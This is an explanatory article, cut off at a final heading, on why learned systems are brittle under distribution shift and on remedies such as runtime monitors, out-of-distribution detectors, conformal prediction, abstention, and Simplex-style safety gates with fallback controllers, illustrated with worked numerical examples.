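# Remedies for brittle learned systems: runtime safeguards, realistic data, continued learning and auditable algorithms, and what they cost

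## What makes a learned system brittle, and what can be done about it?

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. To build one that recognises road users, developers collect many pictures, ask people to label them, and run an algorithm that adjusts the program's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. These systems now read medical scans, help to drive cars and answer questions in plain language, in many tasks as well as people do. They also tend to be brittle, meaning that they perform well on inputs like their training data and much worse on others, even where a person would hardly notice the difference. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a racing drone whose control program learned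 by trial and error and beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. On a slightly different track, human champions easily outflew it.

*Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) describes such drops as performance "cliffs" because they come with little warning and the system's output may look as confident as before. It adds that hand-written software can be brittle too, and that a drop in performance does not prove brittleness, since some changes make a task harder for anyone, as a snowstorm slows every driver. Robustness is therefore a matter of degree, best judged by comparing the system with another system, or a person, facing the same change.

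Most brittleness comes from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it meets in use. A program that learned to read scans at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital for military veterans, where the mix of patients is different. The National Academies committee traces such shifts to three sources. The training data may have gaps. Developers may have trained the system on simulations that differ from the real world, because real examples of dangerous situations are scarce. Training that minimises the average error also tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so the system makes more errors wherever the rare cases become common. The extreme form of distribution shift is an out-of-distribution input, of a kind that was absent or very rare in training, such as an animal that never appeared in a self-driving car's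 training data.

A system can also fail on familiar objects if it has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the reason the answer is right. One program for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear, so it can misclassify a dog photographed in snow. An adversarial input is one that someone chose or altered to make the system fail. The National Academies committee shows a photograph of a school bus, with changes too small for the eye to see, that the image-recognition network AlexNet classified as an ostrich.

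Engineers can limit a system's exposure to unfamiliar situations by restricting it to an operating domain, a set of conditions in which it may work. A self-driving car, for example, might be restricted to freeways in daytime and good weather. This provides only limited protection, because the car has to detect when it has left the domain, often with learned vision that also makes mistakes, and because new kinds of objects appear inside the domain too.

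### Why a good test score does not reveal brittleness

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data as a test set, train on the rest, and report accuracy on the test set. The test set therefore shares the training set's peculiarities. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from skin-cancer detection. Doctors had drawn surgical ink around lesions that they judged cancerous, and a network came to rely heavily on the ink. This raises the network's score on test images with the same markings, but it would not help in a clinic that uses the network to help make the diagnosis, because the lesions would not yet be marked.

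Models can lose accuracy even on new test data collected in the same way as the old. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and another standard image collection by closely following the original procedures. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but every model was significantly less accurate on the new images, which suggests that the original tests had overstated their accuracy.

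Models that score equally on a standard test can also differ in how well they handle altered images. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one image-recognition network on the same data with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices during training. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score barely predicted its score on the pixelated images.

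The effect also occurs without artificial damage. The same researchers trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies gave probabilities that were about equally reliable on all four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed visibly on the fifth. D'Amour and colleagues call the underlying problem underspecification, meaning that many different solutions fit the training data and pass the test equally well, and nothing in the procedure selects the one that will hold up elsewhere. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a program's test score whether it will hold up on a new type of camera.

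### Effective robustness

A model that does better than its rivals on shifted data may simply be more accurate in general, not more robust to the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to separate the two in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. In their example, model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy falls by 14 percentage points under the shift, compared with 5 for A.

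To judge the pair one needs to know what is normal. Taori and colleagues evaluated 78 standard models, trained without any special measure for robustness, and found that accuracy on the ordinary test predicted accuracy on several shifted tests almost perfectly. A curve through those models gives a baseline, β, the shifted accuracy to expect from a given ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness, ρ, is whatever a model achieves beyond it:

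ρ = (accuracy on shifted data) − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that standard models scoring 80% on the ordinary test typically score 70% on the shifted one, and those scoring 90% typically score 82%. If model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, its effective robustness is 75 − 70 = +5 points. If model B scores 90% and 76%, its effective robustness is 76 − 82 = −6 points. A typical standard model has an effective robustness of zero at any level of accuracy.

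A model can have positive effective robustness and still not be worth using. Networks trained to resist adversarial inputs averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness to the small changes between neighbouring video frames. But the training also made them less accurate in general, and for one common network design it lowered accuracy on the difficult frames by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change a remedy makes to accuracy on shifted data. A remedy should improve both measures, but few did in 2020. Among accurate models, the best gains in effective robustness on new image collections were around one or two points. These gains came from models trained on much more data, though *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports no gain from size alone when the mix of data stays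 the same.

The tight curve is compatible with the scatter that D'Amour and colleagues found, because the two studies made different comparisons. Taori and colleagues compared models across a wide range of accuracy, mostly on unmodified photographs. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly equal accuracy and saw the widest scatter on artificially corrupted images. On ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in varied settings, their 50 copies varied only about twice as much as on the ordinary test. An ordinary score therefore predicts fairly well how a model will do on a new set of photographs, but it predicts poorly which of two equally accurate models will withstand a particular disturbance.

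### What safety engineering asks for

The National Academies committee distinguishes three qualities that a single accuracy figure combines. Reliability is good performance under expected, controlled conditions. Robustness is continued good performance when conditions depart somewhat from normal, such as a slight shift from the training data. Resilience is the ability to perform, or to recover, under conditions that nobody predicted. A self-driving car might show reliability on the dry roads of its training data, robustness in drizzle, and resilience when a flood has closed half the city. In these terms, a brittle system is reliable but not robust. The committee finds that machine-learning researchers have concentrated on the reliability of single components, have turned to robustness only in recent years, and have left resilience largely unaddressed.

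The best accuracy on ImageNet that the National Academies committee cites is 97.0%, whereas a common requirement for a safety-critical system with an algorithmic component is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Taken literally, these figures mean the learned component makes errors thirty million times too often. The comparison is rough, since it sets the share of photographs misclassified against a failure rate meant for critical subsystems. The 97.0% is also generous, because the 2019 paper it comes from almost certainly counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the program's five best guesses. Counting only the first guess, D'Amour and colleagues measured 86.2% for a near-record network a year later. No plausible correction would remove a gap of seven orders of magnitude, and the committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close it. Engineers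 have to design the whole system so that it stays safe when the learned part is wrong.

Part of the difficulty is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different aims. Frueh (2025) reports in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* that committee member Thomas Dietterich said machine-learning researchers pursue average-case accuracy, but worst-case accuracy matters when a machine could hit a pedestrian. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, added that safety engineers restrict a system's domain until it performs safely, while machine-learning researchers want one model that works everywhere. The committee's main recommendation is therefore a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields. It also found a limitation relevant to every remedy. Methods for detecting new kinds of input, or departures from the operating domain, rely on the assumption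 that the training data already vary in all the ways that matter, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

### Brittleness in the strongest models

The committee described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 and left chatbots aside. Language models have improved enormously since then, which raises the question of whether they are still brittle. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change names, order or visual details but require the same skill and logic. The researchers ran every prompt six times and calculated how often a model would get 16 out of 16 answers right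 if given each of a family's four prompts four times.

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. When all 16 answers had to be right, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small gaps between models also widened. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on consistency.

Some fall is expected from arithmetic alone. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get 16 out of 16 about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). If it instead always solved or always failed any given prompt, the figure would be 89% (0.97⁴). The observed 86% is close to 89%, so many of the best models' errors recur when the same prompt is repeated. Averaged over all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to prompts that a model failed on every run and half to variation between runs.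 In most families where one of the top 12 models failed at all, it had trouble with exactly one prompt and solved the other three every time. This pattern looks like brittleness, but in some cases the failed variant may simply have been harder than the others in its family, since different models often failed the same one (15 of the 18 in one family).

Kelly and colleagues used a language model to sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception; a second model attributed 72%. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so that it reasoned more before answering, lifted its consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Models also still take shortcuts. In 8% of wrong answers, the model being tested had solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise,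 and missed the detail that the researchers had changed.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. Single human raters also got only 90.8% of the original prompts right, and nobody measured how consistently they would answer the variants. The narrower result, which still matters to anyone deploying these models, is that a model can be right 97 times in 100 and remain unreliable on simple tasks its users would never think to check.

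### Four remedies

Jensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a system can stay robust to a change: it can be unaffected by the change, respond suitably to it, or learn from it. Broader training data, safeguards during use, and learning after release correspond roughly to these three routes, respectively. Auditability, the fourth remedy, gives people a chance to find faults before the system is released, though it does not itself keep performance steady.

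Before release, the developer can add more training data or more realistic data, but must pay to collect, label and process it. A runtime safeguard checks, limits or replaces the system's outputs while it is in use, for example through a monitor that estimates whether an output can be trusted. The operator must provide the extra computation, keep staff on call and deal with interruptions to the service. Continued learning changes the system after release, using data encountered in use. The developer must test the system again after each change, and users may find that it has lost an earlier skill. Choosing an auditable algorithm, one whose decisions a person can trace or whose properties someone can prove, is a decision made at the design stage. Any resulting loss of accuracy affects the people who depend on the system's answers.

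## Can a monitor tell when a learned system is likely to be wrong?

A monitor computes a score for each input or output of a learned system and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. It usually doesn't have the right answer, so the score is only a substitute for correctness. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) lists four reasons why a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into classes, may be wrong about an input. The input may be ambiguous, the training labels for such inputs may be unreliable, the training data may contain few examples like it, or it may belong to a class absent from training. Each common monitor detects some of these problems better than others.

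Monitors also differ in what they examine. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach path that the operating domain allows. The second measures brightness, saturation and two similar properties of each image, and rejects values that were extreme in the training images. The third examines numbers inside the network and rejects a detection if they fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections. Adding fog or blur to the images did not change the position data, so the first monitor could not detect it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which an image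 can look valid and produce a confident output although the internal features the network relies on are inactive.

### Confidence and calibration

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. For each class k, a classifier computes a number z_k, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With T = 1, this is the standard "softmax" formula. The monitor takes the largest probability as the confidence and raises an alarm if that confidence is below a threshold such as 0.8.

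Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right, so that 90% of answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the network's raw scores, called logits, by a number T, the "temperature", which is adjusted until the probabilities fit labelled examples kept out of training. If a classifier has two classes with logits 4 and 0, its confidence is 98% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 2. Fitting a single number takes little data. The National Academies committee points out that some systems can repeat the fitting while in use. For example, a self-driving car that predicts the paths of other cars can do this because it learns within seconds where they went.

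Temperature scaling never changes which class ranks highest, and it has little effect on which inputs look most doubtful. It makes a threshold easier to interpret but does not make the monitor much better at finding bad inputs. The fitted temperature is reliable only under conditions like those of the calibration data, so the committee asks for calibration to the conditions after deployment.

### Distance from the training data

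A network turns each input into a list of internal numbers, its features, before it computes the logits. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, explain the most common way to measure how unusual these features are, the Mahalanobis method. The developer runs the training inputs through the network, records the feature vector z of each, and calculates the mean vector μ_k for every class k. The developer also calculates one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary within classes. For a new input, the monitor then computes the squared distance to each class mean:

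d_k = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The novelty score is the smallest of these distances. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more where the training inputs vary little. With a single feature, a deviation of 3 gives a score of 9 if the standard deviation is 1, but a score of 1 if the standard deviation is 3.

Researchers usually report a detector's quality as its AUROC, the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random ordinary one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector 100%. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) compared distance with confidence in an electronic nose, an instrument that identifies plant diseases from airborne chemicals. It left one class out of training at a time and treated that class as novel. Distance in a five-number layer of the network achieved an AUROC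 of 97.1%, while the same network's softmax confidence stayed below 92.8%. The test was fairly easy because the known classes were well separated.

### Disagreement among several models

Developers can also train several models on the same task and treat disagreement as a warning. If two models each give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 50%, their predictions match, which suggests that the picture is ambiguous. If one gives "cat" 100% and the other gives "dog" 100%, the average is still 50% each, but all the uncertainty comes from disagreement. The standard calculation separates the two cases by subtracting the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. The result is 0 bits for the ambiguous picture and 1 bit for the disputed one.

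Disagreement between models can reveal a lack of training data, since models trained on little data may extrapolate differently. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that more training data makes the models agree more on all inputs, including those from classes absent from their training data. In their experiment with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, disagreement became less useful for detecting novel inputs as the training set grew.

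### Tests for gradual drift

Some shifts show up only across many inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the examples of a slowly degrading camera mount and a vision system trained on daytime images but used at night. In both, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between inputs and correct labels, p(y|x), stays the same.

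A basic drift test compares a recent batch of inputs with a reference batch, for example by brightness, and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. An operator who repeats the test every hour and raises an alarm at p < 0.05 should expect about one false alarm in every 20 tests. Repeatedly testing a growing sample does not solve the problem, because such a test is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

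Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem with a calculation that works like a series of bets against the system. They developed it for auditors who choose test cases as they go, but the basic version also suits a stream of results that someone has marked right or wrong. Suppose the system should be at least 95% accurate and the operator wants to detect a fall to 85%. A running total starts at 1. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, about 0.89, and each error multiplies it by 0.15/0.05, which is 3. If accuracy is at least 95%, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is no more than 1 in 20, however often the operator checks. Three errors at the start would bring it to 27 and raise an alarm. Somebody has to supply the right answers for this method. A test on brightness doesn't need them, but it cannot show whether the change does any harm.

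### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The National Academies committee shows three photographs of a fox squirrel with sets built for 99% coverage, all of which include "fox squirrel". A classifier needs four steps to produce such sets:

1. The developer sets aside n labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.
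2. For each example, the developer calculates a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
3. To allow an error rate α, the developer sorts the scores and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the quantile, q.
4. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than q.

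With 999 examples and α = 0.01, q is the 990th smallest score. If q is 0.97, the set includes every label the classifier gives a probability of at least 3%. A large set indicates that the classifier cannot narrow down the answer, so a monitor can also use the set's size as its score.

The guarantee depends on the calibration examples and the new input being exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The score of the new input's correct label is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being among the first 990. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, although a poor classifier produces large sets. But the 99% is an average over all inputs, so coverage may be much lower for a rare kind of patient.

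This argument no longer holds if the data distribution shifts. If a hospital calibrates the classifier on one scanner and then buys another, the classifier may tend to give correct labels lower probabilities than before. If, say, 8% of correct labels now score above q, the sets miss the correct label 8% of the time instead of 1%, and the calculation does not show the increase. If the input belongs to a class absent from training, no set can contain the correct label.

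### Abstention

A system with a monitor can abstain, or give no answer, when the score is bad and leave the case to a fallback. Its coverage is the share of inputs it still answers. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs, and it then abstains on the 200 inputs with the lowest confidence, which include 70 of the errors. Coverage falls from 100% to 80%, and the error rate among the remaining answers falls from 10% to 3.75% (30 in 800), but the system also withholds 130 correct answers.

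Repeating this for every threshold gives a curve of error against coverage. The curve is flat if the score is useless, because abstaining then removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion. A perfect score brings the error rate to zero at 90% coverage. The area under the curve summarises the monitor's quality in one number, but an operator needs the full curve to see how many answers the system must withhold to reach a given error rate.

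### Why most alarms about rare inputs are false

A detector that does well in tests can still produce almost nothing but false alarms if novel inputs are rare. Suppose a system receives one million inputs a day, of which 100 are novel, and its detector catches 95% of novel inputs but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. Each day it would flag 95 novel inputs and about 50,000 ordinary ones.

| | Inputs per day | Flagged | Not flagged |
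|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 49,995 | 949,905 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are genuine, or about 1 in 527. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector could flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 ordinary inputs. AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common novel inputs are.

The 95% in this example is also optimistic. At the same 5% rate of false alarms, the electronic nose detected 87.3% of novel samples. Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detectors on 14 image classifiers and found that, at this rate, the detectors missed over 60% of novel images on average.

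### Novelty and error are different things

Some of the 49,995 false alarms may be useful, because a system also makes mistakes on ordinary inputs. An alarm about a novel input may also be unnecessary, because the system may handle it correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with a classifier of small photographs. The classifier was right on 93.7% of the original images and on 80.4% after the researchers doubled their brightness. A perfect detector of brightened images would reject all of them, including the 80.4% that the classifier got right, and accept every original image, including the 6.3% that the classifier got wrong.

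Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data. They concluded that good results at detecting novelty can give a false impression of safety, and that the monitor best at detecting novelty may not be the best at catching errors. They therefore recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies in which methods optimised to detect novelty did worse at detecting wrong answers.

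Novelty scores also do little to distinguish harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that several standard scores separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones but overlapped heavily across different types of unfamiliar image. Practitioners have not settled on what to measure either. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues held ten interviews, mostly with developers of critical systems for cars and telephone networks. Five people reported difficulty defining a monitor's measures and limits.

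### Results on realistic shifts

The most informative recent comparison, *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), tested 24 detectors on 14 datasets of tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. Its main test used related but unfamiliar images, such as cells from other cancers, instruments from other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours. The table gives AUROC in per cent for four of the detectors.

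| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgical video | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in all layers (MDSEns) | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 |
| Features and logits combined (ViM) | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Distance in one late layer | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |
| Softmax confidence | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |

Confidence was barely better than chance, and temperature scaling did not help (52.8% on average). The surgical classifier's confidence averaged 79% when it recognised a grasping tool in familiar video, but 94% when it reported the same tool in video of robotic kidney surgery on pigs. On the pig images, the confidence-based detectors had an average AUROC of 33.7%, so they usually ranked those images as more normal than the familiar ones.

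MDSEns had an excellent result, but Gutbrod and colleagues caution that it did much worse on a different type of cell photographed with the same scanner at the same institution. It seems to respond largely to changes in the equipment, whereas a hospital would want an alarm about an unfamiliar disease even when the scanner is familiar.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, give a further reason for doubt. Developers often tune a detector with sample novel images and then test it on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang tested detectors on a collection not used for tuning. For detectors that applied a linear formula to all of a network's features, average AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.7% on ImageNet networks. On networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, it fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% of a simple untuned score. The tuned detectors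 had mostly learned to recognise a particular collection. MDSEns also used sample images from the collections on which Gutbrod and colleagues tested it, so its 96.1% may be too high. The common practice of choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection did not inflate results in this way.

No detector is best in every setting. Gutbrod and colleagues found that methods based on features did better on medical images, while those based on probabilities or logits did better on everyday photographs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best choice also depends on the type of network and the size of the shift, although simple probability scores were consistently best at finding misclassified ordinary images. They used eight measurements of a network's features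 to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors without any novel data. The best detector on the shortlist came 55–80% closer to the best available one than the strongest single detector did, but the user would still have to choose from the list.

### Can a detector find novelty that its features do not represent?

The main objection to all these monitors is that a classifier learns features that separate its training classes, and nothing in its training leads it to learn features that would distinguish anything else. Dietterich and Guyer proposed that detectors therefore work by registering the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. In a network trained on six classes of small photographs, a familiar image strongly activated about ten features, while an image from one of four unfamiliar classes activated about six. In a separate experiment with 857 images of unfamiliar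 objects, weaker activation of features tied to the object explained nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

On this account, a detector should fail when a novel object shares the features of a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of only 53.7%, because the network had never been trained to separate dogs from cats. Confidence has the same weakness, since a classifier computes its logits from the same features. More generally, *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which kinds of novelty matter.

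Adding examples of novelty to the training data helps only if they resemble the novel inputs that come later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network detected bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to be uncertain about a broad set of unfamiliar images improved detection in most of their tests, but it lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

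A more promising reply is that large pretrained models learn from far more varied images and so have richer features. *Know Yourself Better* (2024) found that networks trained on more data learned more diverse features and detected unseen classes better. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the large pretrained models CLIP and DINOv2 beat models pretrained on ImageNet by a large margin, though DINOv2 still did poorly on some categories.

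To measure how much of the problem remains, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, which gave it information no real detector would have. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult collection. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might do better. Real detectors did worse, since they cannot know in advance which features will matter. On four ImageNet networks, choosing the most useful features in hindsight raised the Mahalanobis method's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but features chosen for one collection could make detection worse on another.

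The objection therefore holds almost fully for a network trained on a few classes, and richer features reduce the problem but do not remove it. CLIP and DINOv2 date from 2021 and 2023, so newer models may do better. Some of the remaining error may also come from how detectors use the features. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, found that a classifier's last layer suppresses information that could help detect unknown classes, and that using this information improved detection. Adapting a pretrained model to a narrow task may worsen detection. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that more training examples of the known classes did not always improve detection with CLIP, and suggests that the adapted model becomes overconfident.

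A monitor therefore also needs testing. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues recommend trying it on artificially altered inputs before release, logging its decisions in use, and recalibrating it at set intervals. The logs can reveal failures that the monitor missed.

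## How does a runtime gate with a fallback work, and what does it guarantee?

A gate checks whether a proposed action would leave the system in a state from which a simpler controller, the fallback, could still keep it safe. If so, the gate admits the action, even if it is a poor choice. Otherwise the gate rejects it and the fallback takes over. Unlike a monitor, a gate can often work without estimating whether the learned system is likely to be wrong.

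### The Simplex architecture

Most gates of this kind descend from Simplex, a design by Lui Sha. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) aimed to let engineers upgrade control software in a running plant even if the new modules contained errors. Sha generalised the idea in a 2001 paper, and Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system is as safe as the first and has the features of the second.

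In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo explains the principle with sorting. Suppose programmers can verify a slow sorting algorithm but not a fast one. They can run the fast algorithm first and pass its output to the slow one. The slow algorithm finishes quickly if the list is already in order and corrects it otherwise.

For a machine, the design works as follows:

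1. A high-performance controller, which may contain a neural network, proposes an action. Nobody has verified it.
2. A simple controller stands ready as the fallback. Engineers have verified that it works.
3. Engineers calculate the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can return the machine to normal operation without breaking any limit on the way.
4. The high-performance controller stays in charge while the machine remains in the recovery region. When its next action would take the machine outside, the gate hands control to the simple controller.

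The recovery region is smaller than the set of permitted states. A car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall is still in a permitted state, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash, so the gate has to act much earlier. If linear equations describe the machine well enough, engineers can compute an ellipsoid of states within which the simple controller will always keep the machine. Where no precise model exists, as in many chemical plants, they may have to determine the region by experiment.

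Sha argues for a simple fallback instead of several complex programs that vote, because budgets are limited. In his model, a program's reliability is exp(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E the effort spent on it. Suppose one team with the whole budget would write a program that is 90% reliable. Three teams with a third of the budget each would write programs that are 73% reliable, and a majority vote among them would be only 82% reliable. Voting is more reliable once a single program would exceed about 96%, but only if the three programs fail independently, which is hard to ensure. The Boeing 777 pairs a sophisticated new flight controller with a secondary one based on the older 747.

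Even the fallback can be difficult to verify, so *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) explores a version of Simplex that uses checks during operation instead of verifying the fallback in advance.

### A braking example

Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the example of a warehouse robot whose learned planner proposes a speed. To stop from speed v, the robot needs a distance of

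d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m

Here τ is the delay before the brakes act, a is the deceleration and m is a safety margin. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m of clear floor. If a pallet blocks its view and it can rely on only 0.8 m, the gate should reject the proposed speed, regardless of the planner's confidence.

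For a moving robot, the gate has to apply this check to the state that the next action would produce. Suppose the gate decides every 0.1 s, and the robot is travelling at 1.2 m/s with 1.10 m clear. Another 0.1 s of travel would leave 0.98 m, which is enough to stop, so the gate admits the action. The following action would leave only 0.86 m, so the gate rejects it and brakes, and the robot stops 0.23 m from the obstacle.

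This check uses nothing from inside the planner, but it depends on correct values for the clearance, the delay and the brakes. As Or describes, an out-of-date map can make a blocked aisle appear clear. A gate that relies on the same map would allow the collision.

### Filters that correct the action

A safety filter can avoid an unnecessary full stop by replacing the proposed action with the closest one that satisfies the safety conditions. Suppose the robot is moving slowly with 0.8 m clear ahead, and its planner proposes accelerating to 1.2 m/s. A Simplex gate would switch to the fallback and brake, whereas a filter would limit the robot to 1.04 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop within that distance.

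Many filters use a control barrier function, h. Engineers choose h so that it is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter then admits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

The condition lets h shrink no faster than α times its current value. Suppose a robot can change its speed instantly, h is its distance from a wall, and α is 1 per second. The robot may approach at up to 3 m/s when it is 3 m away and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away, so it slows down as it gets closer and never hits the wall. Real robots take time to brake, and the difficult part of the method is finding an h that allows for this.

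Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Engineers describe the task as a finite set of states and mark some as forbidden. A computer works backwards from these to find every action after which the program might be unable to avoid a forbidden state. The shield removes these actions from the program's choices, or replaces one if the program selects it. It can also operate during training, when the program is still trying actions at random. The calculation takes a lot of computing for detailed models, because ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states.

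### Can developers replace the learned component freely?

The main attraction of all these designs is that developers can, in principle, retrain or replace the learned component without repeating the safety argument, which concerns the gate and the fallback. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out the conditions under which this holds and showed that one common type of gate does not meet them.

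That type of gate tests each proposed action separately, for example with a simulation or a second learned model. Suppose it wrongly admits an unsafe action with probability a. Many planners respond to a rejection by proposing something else, and the machine carries out the first proposal that passes. If all k proposals are unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the gate rejects every one of them with probability (1 − a)^k. The probability that an unsafe action gets through is therefore

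1 − (1 − a)^k

With a = 0.05, this probability is 0.40 for ten proposals and 0.92 for fifty. Ordinary retrying has the same effect as a deliberate attempt to defeat the gate.

The risk from retries depends on how the gate's errors are related. If the gate makes the same error on every proposal, retries add no risk. In the worst case, the risk after k proposals is k × a, where a is the chance that the gate wrongly admits an unsafe action. At a = 0.05, an error is then certain within 20 proposals. A developer could allow for this by capping the number of tries and making the test stricter. To keep the total risk at 5% over fifty tries, the gate could wrongly admit only about one unsafe action in 1,000. That limit on total risk no longer holds if a new planner makes more than fifty tries, so the developer can no longer replace the planner freely.

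### Certifying a whole set of actions

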